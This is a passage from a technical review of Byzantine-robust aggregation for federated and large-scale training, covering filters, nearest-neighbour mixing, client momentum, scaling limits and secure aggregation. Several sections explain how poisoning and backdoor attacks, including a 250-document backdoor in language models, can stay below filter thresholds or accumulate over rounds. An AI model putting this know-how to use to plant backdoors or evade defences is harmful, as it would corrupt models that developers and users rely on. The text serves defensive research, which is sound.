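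Suppose all 100 clients in the running example are honest and their updates have variance 1 in every direction, but ten clients hold a rare kind of data that places their updates 20 units from the rest. These ten look just like the corrupted group in the original example. A filter with a threshold of 9 removes them, which moves the average 2 units away from the true mean, and the model learns almost nothing from their data. The 2017 filter made the same mistake with the few people from Turkey in the genetic data.

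The server could raise the threshold to keep the minority's contribution, but this would let an attacker move the average further. With all clients included, the honest top eigenvalue is 37, so a threshold of nine times that value is 333. The filter would then keep the ten clients, but by the earlier formula an attacker with a tenth of the vectors could move the average by about 6 units.

The main tests of strong aggregators mostly avoided the problem by giving clients similarly distributed data. Zhu and colleagues, and Choudhary and colleagues in 2024, assigned training images to clients at random, so every client had the same mix of classes on average. Allouah and colleagues also used identically distributed data when they tested CAF with 100 clients.

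The tests of CAF on data that differed between clients had only ten honest clients. A Dirichlet distribution with parameter α divided each class among the clients, with a smaller α giving a more uneven split. CAF's accuracy of about 90% against wrong labels comes from tests with five malicious clients on MNIST at α = 1 and three on Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.1. This accuracy is an average over the whole test set, so it would hardly change if a filter ignored a few clients with rare data.

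### Nearest-neighbour mixing and bucketing

Two methods make honest vectors more alike before the server aggregates them. One is bucketing, the random grouping and averaging that Zhu and colleagues used to improve their statistical rate. If one client has only pictures of the digit 3 and another has only 7s, the average of their updates is more typical than either update. The drawback is again a larger corrupted fraction, which rises from 24% to about 41% when four of 17 clients are malicious and updates are averaged in pairs.

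Nearest-neighbour mixing, which *Fixing by Mixing* introduced, involves no randomness. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself, and then applies an ordinary robust rule to the results. Suppose the squared error of that rule is at most κ times the total variance of the honest vectors. After mixing, the coefficient is at most

κ′ = [8f/(n − f)] · (κ + 1).

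If f is a small fraction of n, κ′ is of order f/n, which is the best possible. The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum do not achieve this order on their own.

*Fixing by Mixing* tested both methods on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, at α = 0.1. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table shows each rule's accuracy in percent under the most harmful of five attacks.

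| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing clearly worked best with every aggregation rule, though the models still lost at least 19 points of accuracy. Bucketing made the geometric median worse. The figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform, because they record the highest accuracy at any point in training, and someone running a server under attack may not know when to stop training.

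Mimic, one of the five attacks, exploits differences between clients. The malicious clients copy an honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much weight. No rule can recognise the copy by its position, because it is identical to an honest vector. Under this attack, accuracy with the coordinate-wise median fell to 64.0%, but with mixing it stayed at 97.4%.

The proof does not explain these results. The new coefficient can be smaller than the old one only if 8f/(n − f) is below 1, which requires fewer than a ninth of the clients to be malicious. With four malicious clients out of 17, the factor is about 2.5, so mixing weakens the guarantee even though the accuracy improved. Gaucher and colleagues describe another form of mixing that halves the factor, but in this test it would still be above 1, at about 1.2.

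Mixing does not necessarily protect minorities either. In the earlier example, ten of the 100 honest clients hold rare data, and their vectors are 20 units from the majority's, ignoring the scatter within each group. If the server sets f to 10, each majority vector's 90 nearest neighbours are all in the majority, so mixing leaves it unchanged. Each minority vector becomes the average of ten minority vectors and 80 majority vectors, which is 2.2 units from the majority. The average of all the mixed vectors is then 0.22 units from the majority, while the honest mean is 2 units away. Mixing makes the clients appear to agree by removing almost nine tenths of the minority's influence on the average.

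*Fixing by Mixing* presents the running time of mixing as an advantage over filters that use eigenvectors, because mixing takes on the order of n²d operations, which is linear in d. A whole-vector filter can match this running time, because computing the Gram matrix also takes on the order of n²d operations.

### Guarantees stated by the top eigenvalue

G² adds up the differences between clients in all directions. For CAF, Allouah and colleagues use a smaller quantity, G_cov², which bounds the variance of the honest clients' gradients along any single direction. They prove that for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the average squared length of the true gradient falls to the order of κ · G_cov², where κ is CAF's coefficient.

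How much this improves on G² depends on how the clients differ. If ten honest clients each hold one digit and their gradients are equally far apart, the differences spread evenly over nine directions. G² is then nine times G_cov², so the limit on the gradient's length is a third as large. Adding clients may not raise this ratio much if they differ mainly in their mix of classes, because the proportions of ten classes can vary in only nine independent ways. If the clients' gradients differ along only one direction, the two measures are equal and the strong bound offers no improvement.

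Gaucher and colleagues generalised this approach in 2026. Their definition of robustness requires an aggregator's squared error to be at most ν times some suitable measure of the size of the honest covariance matrix. CAF meets this definition with ν of order f/(n − 2f) when the measure is the top eigenvalue. They note that using this measure can reduce the error by a factor of up to √d when the honest vectors vary almost equally in all directions. When there are more parameters than clients, however, the factor is at most about √(n − f), by the argument above.

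For convex losses, which exclude those of neural networks, they then bound the aggregated gradient's squared error at any parameters w by

2ν · G̃² + (2νΔ²/μ²) · ‖∇L_H(w)‖².

Here G̃² is the top eigenvalue of the clients' gradients at the best parameters, and Δ limits how much one client's curvature can differ from the average. The first term sets the final error.

The second term can prevent training from working. Gradient descent is only guaranteed to make progress if this term's coefficient is below 1, because otherwise the error could be as large as the gradient. With 100 clients, f = 10 and CAF's coefficient of 0.84, Δ must be less than about 0.77μ. This means the clients' curvatures can differ by at most about three quarters of the smallest curvature of the average loss. Many convex problems have almost flat directions, which make μ tiny and the condition very strict.

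### What the server has to know

Every method described here must be given an upper limit on the number of corrupted vectors, and setting it too low can remove all protection. Suppose ten of 100 vectors are corrupted and lie at distance 20, as in the original example, but the server runs CAF with f = 5. The first round removes all ten and a total weight of about 1.4 from the honest vectors. The remaining weight, 88.6, is below n − 2f = 90, so the loop ends before CAF computes a new mean. CAF then returns the only mean it has saved, the plain average of all 100 vectors. The same happens if the attacker moves the ten vectors farther away, so the error has no limit. With f = 6, the loop would run once more and CAF would return a mean close to the honest one.

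Setting the limit too high is safer but weakens the error guarantee. If the honest vectors have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, the bound on CAF's error rises from 0.92 for f = 10 to 2.8 for f = 30. The filter also removes more weight before it stops, which puts honest minorities at greater risk.

The original filter also needs the honest variance. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* describes RandEigen's stopping rule as an "equivalent heuristic" that removes this requirement. The decoy example showed that the two rules are not equivalent, but avoiding a fixed threshold is still useful because the honest variance changes during training.

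Xie and colleagues found that the top eigenvalues are roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. If clients increase their batches from 100 to 400 examples, the variance falls to a quarter. A threshold set for the smaller batches then allows twice as much error relative to the spread of honest updates. The learning rate has an even stronger effect, since the variance of a one-step update grows with the square of the learning rate. Reducing the rate tenfold, as many training schedules do, cuts the variance by a factor of 100. If the variance rises instead, it may exceed a fixed threshold, and the filter then starts to discard honest clients.

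Zhu and colleagues' settings show how hard it is to choose the variance bound by hand. For one attack, they raised the learning rate a hundredfold but the bound only tenfold. With the same gradients, the variance of one-step updates would have grown by a factor of 10,000. The smaller increase may have been reasonable, because that test started from a trained model and clients took many local steps. But they could not have worked out which value to use from the theorem's formula.

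The directions of greatest variance can shift too. In some of the successful fine-tuning runs in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, the gradients' variance shifted among directions before settling, while in another it was spread fairly evenly from the start. In failed runs with a learning rate of 0.001, the variance stayed concentrated for long periods or kept fluctuating. A threshold measured early in training may therefore be wrong later, even if the total variance stays the same.

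The closest experimental evidence on fixed settings concerns clipping, which shortens any vector longer than a given limit. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) trained MNIST classifiers with 15 clients, using clipping, nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. With three malicious clients and data split at α = 0.1, a clipping limit of 2 was the best of the four tested. With four malicious clients, the same limit gave accuracy below 50% under the worst attack. When the clients' data differed even more, a limit of 20 worked much better than 2. They also proved that clipping at any fixed limit removes the kind of guarantee that the trimmed mean has on its own.

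Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping, sets the limit from the vectors received in each round. It shortens the k longest vectors to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down. With 15 clients and f = 3, it shortens the four longest. The method matched or beat the best fixed limit in every configuration of this test, and it preserves the trimmed mean's guarantee up to a factor of three. Like CAF, it adapts to changes in the honest vectors but still needs f. The server cannot work out f from the vectors alone, because ten honest clients with unusual data can send the same vectors as ten malicious ones.

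## Does a small error at each step protect the trained model?

A limit on the error at each step stops an attacker from wrecking a model in a few steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be accurate or free of backdoors. Training takes thousands of steps, so small errors can add up if they all point the same way, and some attacks work with very little error at any step.

### What the guarantee covers

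For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Zhu and colleagues bound only the smallest true gradient that training encounters. The bound follows from what one step can do. Suppose the aggregated gradient is within Δ of the true gradient ∇F(w), and the learning rate is 1/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. One step then changes the loss F by at most

(Δ² − ‖∇F(w)‖²) / 2L.

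The loss must therefore fall for as long as the true gradient is longer than Δ. Adding up these changes over T steps gives the bound stated earlier, which holds for at least one step:

‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ (2L/T) · (F(w₀) − F(w*)) + Δ².

The first term shrinks as training continues, but Δ² does not, so the bound never falls below Δ². If L = 10 and the loss starts 2 above its minimum, the first term falls to 0.01 after 4,000 steps. With Δ = 0.5, Δ² is 0.25, and the bound cannot guarantee a gradient shorter than 0.5 however long training continues.

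An attacker who can cause any error up to Δ can hold training at this floor. Once the true gradient has length at most Δ, the attacker can cancel it, and the parameters stop moving. If the gradient is shorter than Δ, the attacker can even increase the loss. The theorem also does not identify which step has the small gradient, so the final model may be worse than an earlier one.

A small gradient is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, if a network with several layers sorts images into ten equally common classes and all its weights and biases are zero, it gives the same output for every image and is right 10% of the time. Yet its gradient is zero, because changing a weight in one layer has no effect while the weights in the other layers are zero. Random starting weights keep real training away from this point, but the theorem does not rule out other poor ones. For convex losses, the theorem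 also limits the loss itself to roughly 16Δ times the distance between the starting parameters and the best ones.

The guarantee does not protect against backdoors, even if Δ is zero. F is the average loss on ordinary inputs, and almost none of these contain the attacker's trigger. Two models can have the same loss and gradient on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to the trigger.

### Errors that agree over time

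An attacker can cause an error in the same direction at every step, while sampling noise changes direction. In the earlier example of 100 vectors with 320,000 coordinates, errors of 18 per step add up to 18T after T steps, but sampling noise of 57 per step grows only to about 57√T. The attacker's total error exceeds the noise after about ten steps, unless the true gradient counteracts it.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects every method that ignores which client sent which vector. That includes any server that looks only at the current round, so it covers filtering as well as the median and Krum. If there are enough clients, some strongly convex problem exists on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of

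εσ²/μ,

however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss.

The earlier argument against chunking also applies here, with rounds in place of chunks. Suppose a model has one parameter, and in every round about a tenth of the gradients contain an extra value of 3.16. A server that does not track the senders cannot tell whether different honest clients happen to draw this value each time or the same malicious clients keep sending it. If the loss has curvature μ = 1, the best parameter values in the two cases are 0.32 apart, and settling halfway between them raises the loss by only 0.0125. If the loss is flatter, with μ = 0.01, the best values are 32 apart and settling halfway raises the loss by 1.25.

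Whole-vector filtering lets the server notice that a client is unusual in every chunk, but not that it is slightly unusual in every round.

Karimireddy and colleagues also showed the problem on CIFAR10, using an attack that hides small shifts within the natural spread of honest gradients. Every robust rule they tested lost significant accuracy when it used no history. The rules included Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median, but no filter. The researchers doubted at the time that better mean estimation would improve training.

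Errors can point in the same direction at every step even without an attacker. On one skewed distribution in the same paper, the mean is 1.5 but the median is about 1.26, so a server that uses the median makes the same error in every round. In a test on MNIST, each digit class was half as common as the one before. Models trained with median-based rules or Krum learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75% of the data. A filter that repeatedly discards honest vectors from the long tail of a skewed distribution could cause the same kind of error.

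### Client momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each client to send a running average of its gradients:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t−1),

where gᵢ(t) is client i's new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. This is momentum, a common technique in training, except that each client applies it before the server aggregates. Random noise in honest gradients averages out, while a shift that a malicious client repeats in every round stays the same size and becomes easier to see.

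If a client's gradients vary independently around a fixed mean, momentum multiplies their variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 when β = 0.9. In the running example, where the threshold is 9, an attacker could shift the average by 0.95 without momentum. With momentum, the honest variance falls to 0.053. If the server also lowers the threshold to nine times the new variance, the possible shift falls to about 0.22. If the server leaves the threshold at 9, momentum does not limit the attack.

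Momentum removes the floor in theory. As training continues, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to

√[(σ²/T) · (1/n + ε)],

leaving out constants. For 100 clients with ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, this is 0.01 after 1,100 rounds and 0.001 after 110,000. The learning rate must shrink for longer runs, and the momentum must increase, so that old gradients are still relevant when the server uses them. As Zhu and colleagues pointed out, the result also relies on honest clients drawing new examples in every round. If the clients' data differ, the limit that *Fixing by Mixing* described still applies.

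The theorem holds for any aggregator whose squared error is at most cε times the average squared distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues used centred clipping, which caps the length of each vector's difference from the previous round's result and adds the average of the capped differences to that result. They proved c = 4,000 for this rule but did not try to find the best constant. The bound for CAF, the whole-vector filter that needs no threshold, gives a c of only about 4 when ε is at most 0.1. In principle, client momentum therefore works well with strong aggregation.

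In tests with 25 clients on CIFAR10, momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping was nearly as accurate as training without an attack. Later work has built on the idea; *DP-BREM* (2023), for example, adds privacy noise to the aggregated client momentum.

The main experiments on filtering did not combine the two methods. Zhu and colleagues used local training, which averages out some noise within each round, but they mention no momentum carried over from earlier rounds. They compared filtering with other methods, including the protocol of Karimireddy and colleagues, and reported that each of the others failed under at least one attack. In Lee and colleagues' procedure for RandEigen, clients send raw gradients. Their version for the Adam optimiser uses momentum, but the server applies it after aggregation, when the attacker's error is already in the average. Smoothing does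 not remove an error that is the same in every round.

Client momentum also depends on the same clients being malicious in every round. If the attacker can control different clients in different rounds, the lower limit applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) tested this with three clients that all used momentum. When the attacker switched between clients over 3,000 rounds, the error settled at a high level for every momentum setting tried. Corrupted gradients stay in a client's running average after the attacker has moved on, so eventually every client's average is corrupted.

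Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which is feasible for a few dozen hospitals or banks. But if a system picks 100 phones per round from a pool of a billion, a phone will rarely take part twice, so it has no recent history to average. Central training on web text has a similar problem, because a document that appears only once has no earlier gradient.

### Backdoors that need little bias

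A backdoor may not require an attacker to move the average far, either at once or over time. Honest data do not contain the trigger, so honest gradients do little to undo a small push in a direction that affects only inputs with the trigger. The methods discussed so far assume that an attacker has to make a large change to the average.

A filter is also least strict in such directions, because its threshold depends on the direction in which honest vectors vary most. Suppose the honest standard deviation is 1 in the noisiest direction but only 0.01 in a second direction that affects the trigger. With a threshold of 9, ten corrupted vectors out of 100 can lie at a distance of 10 in the second direction without being removed. That distance is 1,000 times the honest standard deviation there, and the ten vectors move the average by 1 at every step. This is a worst case, and how closely real backdoors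 approach it is unknown.

The backdoor attacks that RandEigen stopped produced gradients that stood out from the honest ones. Lee and colleagues cite a different attack that makes the internal representations of poisoned examples statistically indistinguishable from those of clean examples. They concede that defences like theirs would fail if an attacker could do the same with gradients. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the assumptions behind provable defences, including Sever, usually fail when attackers also try to avoid detection.

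The designers of these methods never presented them as a complete defence. Lee and colleagues write that limiting bias "does not imply a complete defense against all possible poisoning attacks". They treat attacks that stay within the bias bound as out of scope and leave a systematic study of them to future work. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study.

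A bias bound is still useful within that scope because it turns a sudden collapse into a slow drift, which an operator can notice by checking accuracy on trusted data. These checks do not reveal a backdoor unless the data contains the trigger.

### A few hundred documents

Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with 250 documents, the clearest case of an attack that involves very little data. They trained 72 models from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's.

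The pattern also held for other backdoors and other stages of training. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, a model fine-tuned on poisoned data learned to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean fine-tuning data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

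Rough arithmetic shows why this is hard for a gradient filter. If the largest model trains on its 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) in batches of 1,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens each, there are 130,000 batches, and only about one in 520 contains a poisoned document. Filtering works by finding a group of vectors displaced in the same direction, but here the group is spread over the whole run, and nearly every batch contains at most one or two of its members.

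A single vector has little effect on the variance. If the honest variance is 1 and the threshold is 9, one vector among 1,000 could be about 89 standard deviations from the rest without triggering the filter. A filter without a threshold might remove such a vector, but only if its gradient was unusual, and it would also discard honest vectors.

Comparing all the gradients at once, as Sever does, would put the poisoned ones together, but they would be a tiny fraction of the total. At a poisoned share of 0.00016%, spectral signatures are guaranteed to separate the clean and poisoned groups only if the groups are about 1,900 standard deviations apart.

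As of December 2026, no gradient filter appears to have been tested against this attack. The closest evidence is the two central-training tests of RandEigen, which used small image models and much larger poisoned shares. The gradients of documents containing gibberish might be unusual enough to detect, at least early in training.

Souly and colleagues call for defences that work against a constant number of poisoned documents. They suggest screening data before training and checking the finished model for backdoors. In their tests, further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive, so the practical danger is still uncertain.

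### How many attackers are realistic?

Another objection is that strong aggregators protect against attackers who rarely exist. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in large federated systems, an attacker could realistically only poison the data on up to 0.1% of devices or fully control up to 0.01% of them, the share used in the simulations described earlier.

At these realistic levels, data poisoning did little harm even to plain averaging. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR10 and from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters. Full control of clients did more damage, but simple defences prevented most of it. With 1% of clients malicious, the attacks reduced accuracy under existing robust rules by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm-bounding, or clipping at a fixed limit, worked as well as more sophisticated rules.

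The size of the errors makes this result plausible. Suppose 100 clients send updates with a million independent coordinates of variance 1. Honest updates are about 1,000 long, and the sampling noise in their average is about 100. If the server limits the length of every update to 1,000, a single malicious client can shift the average by about 10, or a tenth of the noise. Twenty-five malicious clients could shift it by 250. A strong aggregator therefore has much less practical benefit when malicious clients are rare.

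For systems with up to about 100 organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective even against plain averaging. They also consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software, but this is a judgement about institutions rather than an experimental result. A single malicious organisation would make up a large share of the participants, for example 5% in a system of 20.

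The realistic share of poisoned data is also disputed for central training. Lee and colleagues state that poisoning 1% to 5% of training samples is fairly practical, citing a study of web-scale poisoning by Nicholas Carlini and others. Souly and colleagues cite the same study but give a much lower figure. They say an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training set for language models.

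The argument from realistic shares applies only to untargeted attacks, not to backdoors. Even the lower estimate, 0.27%, is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model Souly and colleagues trained.

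## How large a training run have these methods been shown to serve?

The largest well-documented test of a strong aggregator on all of a model's parameters used a language model with 410 million parameters, 30 clients and about 90 rounds. A later test used a model with a billion parameters, but its clients trained only small add-on matrices, so the filter handled vectors of a few million numbers. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model, which is more than 30 times the size of the 410-million-parameter model and trains for 130,000 steps at the batch size assumed earlier.

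The obstacles to larger tests are mostly practical. A filter needs each client's vector separately, but large training systems add vectors together, compress them or hide them.

### The tests so far

Lee and colleagues write that modern networks typically have more than 2³⁰ (about a billion) parameters. The largest network on which they tested RandEigen, the language model BERT, has an eighth of that number. They ran this test on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card and say that limited computing resources kept it to 20 clients and 20 steps.

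Two later studies of text watermarks used RandEigen on larger models. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, the largest model was a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. On instruction data, it trained for about 91 rounds before it began to overfit. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) tested filtering, the no-regret algorithm and RandEigen on three models, the largest being a LLaMA model with a billion parameters.

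Huang and colleagues' clients used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains pairs of thin matrices. The product of each pair is added to one of the model's large matrices. With their settings, a model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, which is typical at a billion parameters, would have at most about 3.1 million trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model.

*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) reports a test with more clients on GPT-2-Medium, which has 345 million parameters. The table includes this test for comparison, but the paper's evidence has serious problems.

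| Aggregator | Model | Numbers per update | Filtered at once | Clients | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and no-regret, chunked | BERT | 134 million | 1,000 numbers | 20 | 20 |
| CAF | Small image network | 431,080 | Whole vector | 100 | 30 |
| RandEigen | BERT | 134 million | Whole vector | 20 | 20 |
| RandEigen | Pythia | 410 million | One layer or part of one | 30 | 91 |
| RandEigen | LLaMA, adapters only | About 3 million | One layer | 30 | 300 |
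| Spectral Sentinel | GPT-2-Medium | 345 million | One layer | 64 | Not stated |

A round can contain many training steps. In the LLaMA test, each client passed over its 1,280 examples once per round, which is 40 steps in batches of 32. The whole run therefore had about 12,000 local steps, but the server ran the filter only 300 times. All three RandEigen tests fine-tuned a pretrained language model, so they do not show how the filter behaves when one is trained from scratch.

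The evidence on security is also thinner for the larger models. The BERT test included HIDRA and a backdoor attack. In the Pythia and LLaMA tests, the server tried to remove clients that had trained on watermarked text but were not trying to damage the model. When the other clients trained on text generated by the same model as the watermarked text, RandEigen removed about 93% of the updates carrying one common watermark.

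Huang and colleagues then designed a watermarking method that got past RandEigen on all three of their models. It keeps each update close to the honest ones and relies on a small, consistent signal building up over many rounds. When two of 30 clients used it, the watermark was still detectable in the final model. The method is close to an attack designed for RandEigen, although it is meant to work against any aggregator. It also shows in practice that errors too small to filter can add up.

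Research on other robust training methods has not used larger language models. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) trained a language model with 38 million parameters, using the geometric median instead of a filter. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) reports a "larger-scale" test with 20 clients and a model of about 400,000 parameters.

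### The evidence for Spectral Sentinel

Spectral Sentinel compares the eigenvalues of the clients' updates with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues expected from independent random numbers of equal variance. If too many eigenvalues lie above the range the law predicts, or their overall distribution differs too much from the predicted one, the server tries to identify the malicious clients and then averages the updates of the rest.

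In the GPT-2-Medium test, 35% of the 64 clients were malicious. Mishra reports a perplexity of 24.3 after training, compared with 21.1 without an attack and at least 52.8 with every competing method. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If these figures are right, this is one of the strongest results for any robust aggregator on a language model.

However, several of the paper's figures cannot be right or need an explanation:

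- **Model size.** The abstract claims that the method works on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the largest experiment has 345 million. The paper does not give the number of rounds or the type of graphics card for this experiment.
- **Memory.** Mishra states that the full covariance matrix would take 28 gigabytes. A table with 345 million rows and columns would take about 476 petabytes at four bytes per number, which is 17 million times as much.
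- **Compression.** The method replaces the clients' vectors with a smaller set, called a sketch. Mishra recommends a sketch of 512 vectors for language models, but 64 clients send only 64 vectors, so there is nothing to compress. The published procedure also builds a d-by-d matrix after making the sketch.
- **Comparisons.** In a separate test on image data, four different competing methods have the same average accuracy of 63.4% over 12 attacks, and another four all have 58.4%. Exact ties among so many methods are very unlikely.

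The method's main assumption, that honest updates fit the Marchenko–Pastur law, also conflicts with the power law that Xie and colleagues found in the eigenvalues of real gradients. If honest updates follow that power law, a server using the method would raise false alarms.

Mishra also describes a working deployment on Polygon, a public blockchain. The blockchain records a 32-byte fingerprint of each update, and the updates are stored elsewhere. People can later use the fingerprint to check which update a client sent, but the deployment is not evidence that the filter works on large models. Until the GPT-2-Medium test is independently repeated, it is weak evidence that robust aggregation works at that size.

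### Does filtering layer by layer bring back the chunking problem?

Spectral Sentinel examines each layer of the model separately, as does RandEigen in both watermark studies, which is a milder form of chunking. If an attacker can cause an error of the same size in each of 100 layers without being noticed, the total error is √100 = 10 times as large as in one layer. Cutting 410 million parameters into chunks of 1,000 would give 410,000 chunks and multiply the error by about 640.

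Mishra's guarantee for layer-by-layer detection covers only an attack that exceeds a certain size in a single layer, and an attacker could stay below that size in every layer. The paper reports that layer-by-layer detection is 94.3% as effective as examining the whole model, and that detection falls to 73.2% when malicious clients concentrate on particular parts of the model. It reports no test of an attack spread thinly over all the layers, the case that chunking makes dangerous.

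Having few clients, however, limits how much filtering by layer can weaken the worst-case guarantee. Because 30 updates vary in at most 29 directions, the bound is at most √29 (about 5.4) times as large as for whole-vector filtering, regardless of the number of layers.

The actual difference depends on how honest updates vary. The following estimates use the random-matrix formula given earlier, for 30 clients and 100 layers of equal size:

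- If all 410 million coordinates vary independently and equally, filtering by layer makes the bound less than 1% larger.
- If each layer has an effective rank of 4 and the layers vary independently of each other, the bound is about three times as large.

The second case is probably closer to real training, since measurements on small networks found effective ranks of about that size.

*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* split the model because of memory limits, cutting the largest layers into 8 or 16 pieces even on an 80-gigabyte H100 graphics card. In the smallest Pythia model, the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, has about 26 million numbers. Thirty updates to this layer take about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, but RandEigen's random matrix for it would have 26 million rows and about 1,700 columns and take about 176 gigabytes.

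The server does not have to store that matrix. It can generate a few rows at a time, project the matching slice of each update, and add up the results, which gives the same answer as projecting the whole update. It could instead add up the layers' Gram matrices, as it can for chunks. Either way, it could make one decision about each client, which avoids the chunking problem.

### Storing and moving the vectors

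A server can compute a plain average by adding each update to a running total and then deleting the update. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the total takes 14 gigabytes. A filter has to compare the updates before choosing which to keep, so the server must store them all. For 100 updates, that takes 1.4 terabytes, more than seventeen 80-gigabyte graphics cards can hold.

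The updates can stay on disk instead. The server reads them slice by slice to build the Gram matrix, then reads them again to average the ones it keeps. At 5 gigabytes per second, the two passes take about nine minutes. That delay is acceptable if clients train for hours between rounds, but not if a training step takes a few seconds.

Zuo and colleagues speed up distance-based rules by compressing the updates on the server with a random projection, but the server still has to read every full update. In their tests, 50 clients trained image networks such as ResNet18 for 100 rounds, and the server compressed each update to 4,096 numbers. On CIFAR10, this cut the time for Krum from about 8 seconds to 0.07 seconds per aggregation, usually with similar accuracy. By their formula, 4,096 numbers are guaranteed to preserve squared lengths only to within about 50%.

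Clients could compress their own updates and send the short versions first, so that the server could filter before it received the full vectors. But a malicious client could send a harmless short version and then a harmful full update. To check that the two matched, the server would again need each full update separately.

In a data centre, machines usually sum their gradients while passing them around the network, so no machine holds another's complete gradient. Large models are often split across machines, and then no machine holds even its own complete gradient. A filter can still work if each machine collects one slice of every gradient. The machines sum the Gram matrices of their slices. Each machine then runs the same filter on the sum and averages its slice of the gradients the filter keeps.

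With 100 machines and a 7-billion-parameter model, each machine receives about 14 gigabytes of slices. This is about as much network traffic as the usual method of adding gradients produces at this stage, but each machine needs up to 14 gigabytes of extra memory.

Filtering each machine's gradient protects against a faulty machine but is much less useful against poisoned data, because each machine's gradient is an average over several examples. If it covers ten examples and one is poisoned, averaging divides the poisoned example's shift by 10 but the spread of honest gradients by only √10. The shift is then about a third as noticeable as it would be if the filter scored each example separately. Scoring examples separately would require their individual gradients, which take 14 terabytes for a batch of 1,000 sequences.

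The slicing method has another weakness if strangers contribute machines over the internet. The filter protects against bad input vectors only if whoever runs it is honest, and the machine responsible for a slice could report a false table or a false average. Others would have to check its work.

### Compressed updates and newer optimisers

Sending smaller updates reduces the load on memory and networks, but it changes the statistics that the filter relies on. Suppose each client sends a random 1% of its coordinates and multiplies them by 100 to keep the average correct. If the coordinates vary independently, their variance becomes at least 100 times as large. The strong bound on the error then becomes at least ten times as large, even though the attacker is no more capable.

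LoRA causes a different problem, because the change to the model is the product of two matrices. If each matrix were a single number, one client could send 1 and 1 while another sent −1 and −1. Both would be proposing a change of 1, but a filter that compares what they sent would treat them as far apart. Averaging each number separately would give 0 and 0, which is a change of 0. Clients that start each round from the same matrices and make small changes will rarely disagree this much, but a bound on the error in the two matrices still doesn't by itself bound the error in the model.

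The optimiser also affects how much harm a small attack can do. Muon, a recent optimiser for language models, treats the averaged update for each layer as a matrix and makes its singular values, the strengths of its separate directions, roughly equal. If one direction has strength 10 and another 0.01, Muon raises the second to roughly the strength of the first. A strong aggregator could still let an attacker shift the second direction by −0.05. That shift would reverse the direction, and Muon would then apply the reversed direction at full strength.

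The bounds in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* can depend on model size in a related way. Malinovsky and colleagues measure errors by adding up singular values, because this suits Muon better than ordinary distance. Converting a bound from ordinary distance to this measure can multiply it by the square root of a matrix's smaller dimension. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, the factor is 32, and for 100 such matrices together it is 320. So even if a strong aggregator's original bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, the converted bound used for Muon may depend on the model's width.

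### Filtering updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a filter needs to compare, and both workarounds described earlier have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues filter the averages of small groups, but if 10 of 100 clients are malicious and each group has four members, about 34% of the groups will contain a malicious client. The CAF paper instead has clients add noise to their updates, which reduces accuracy.

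A third option is secure multi-party computation, in which several participants jointly calculate a result from pieces of data that reveal nothing individually. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, use it to aggregate updates without a central server. The participants form a tree of small committees, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants. For each coordinate, the committees search for the median:

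1. They choose a value in the middle of the possible range.
2. They count how many participants' numbers are at or below it, without revealing any of the numbers.
3. They add random noise to the count for privacy.
4. They keep the half of the range that should contain the median, and repeat.

Touat and colleagues tested Giskard with up to a million participants, and it tolerates attacks by just under a quarter of them. The busiest participant sent and received close to a thousand times less data than with the nearest competing method.

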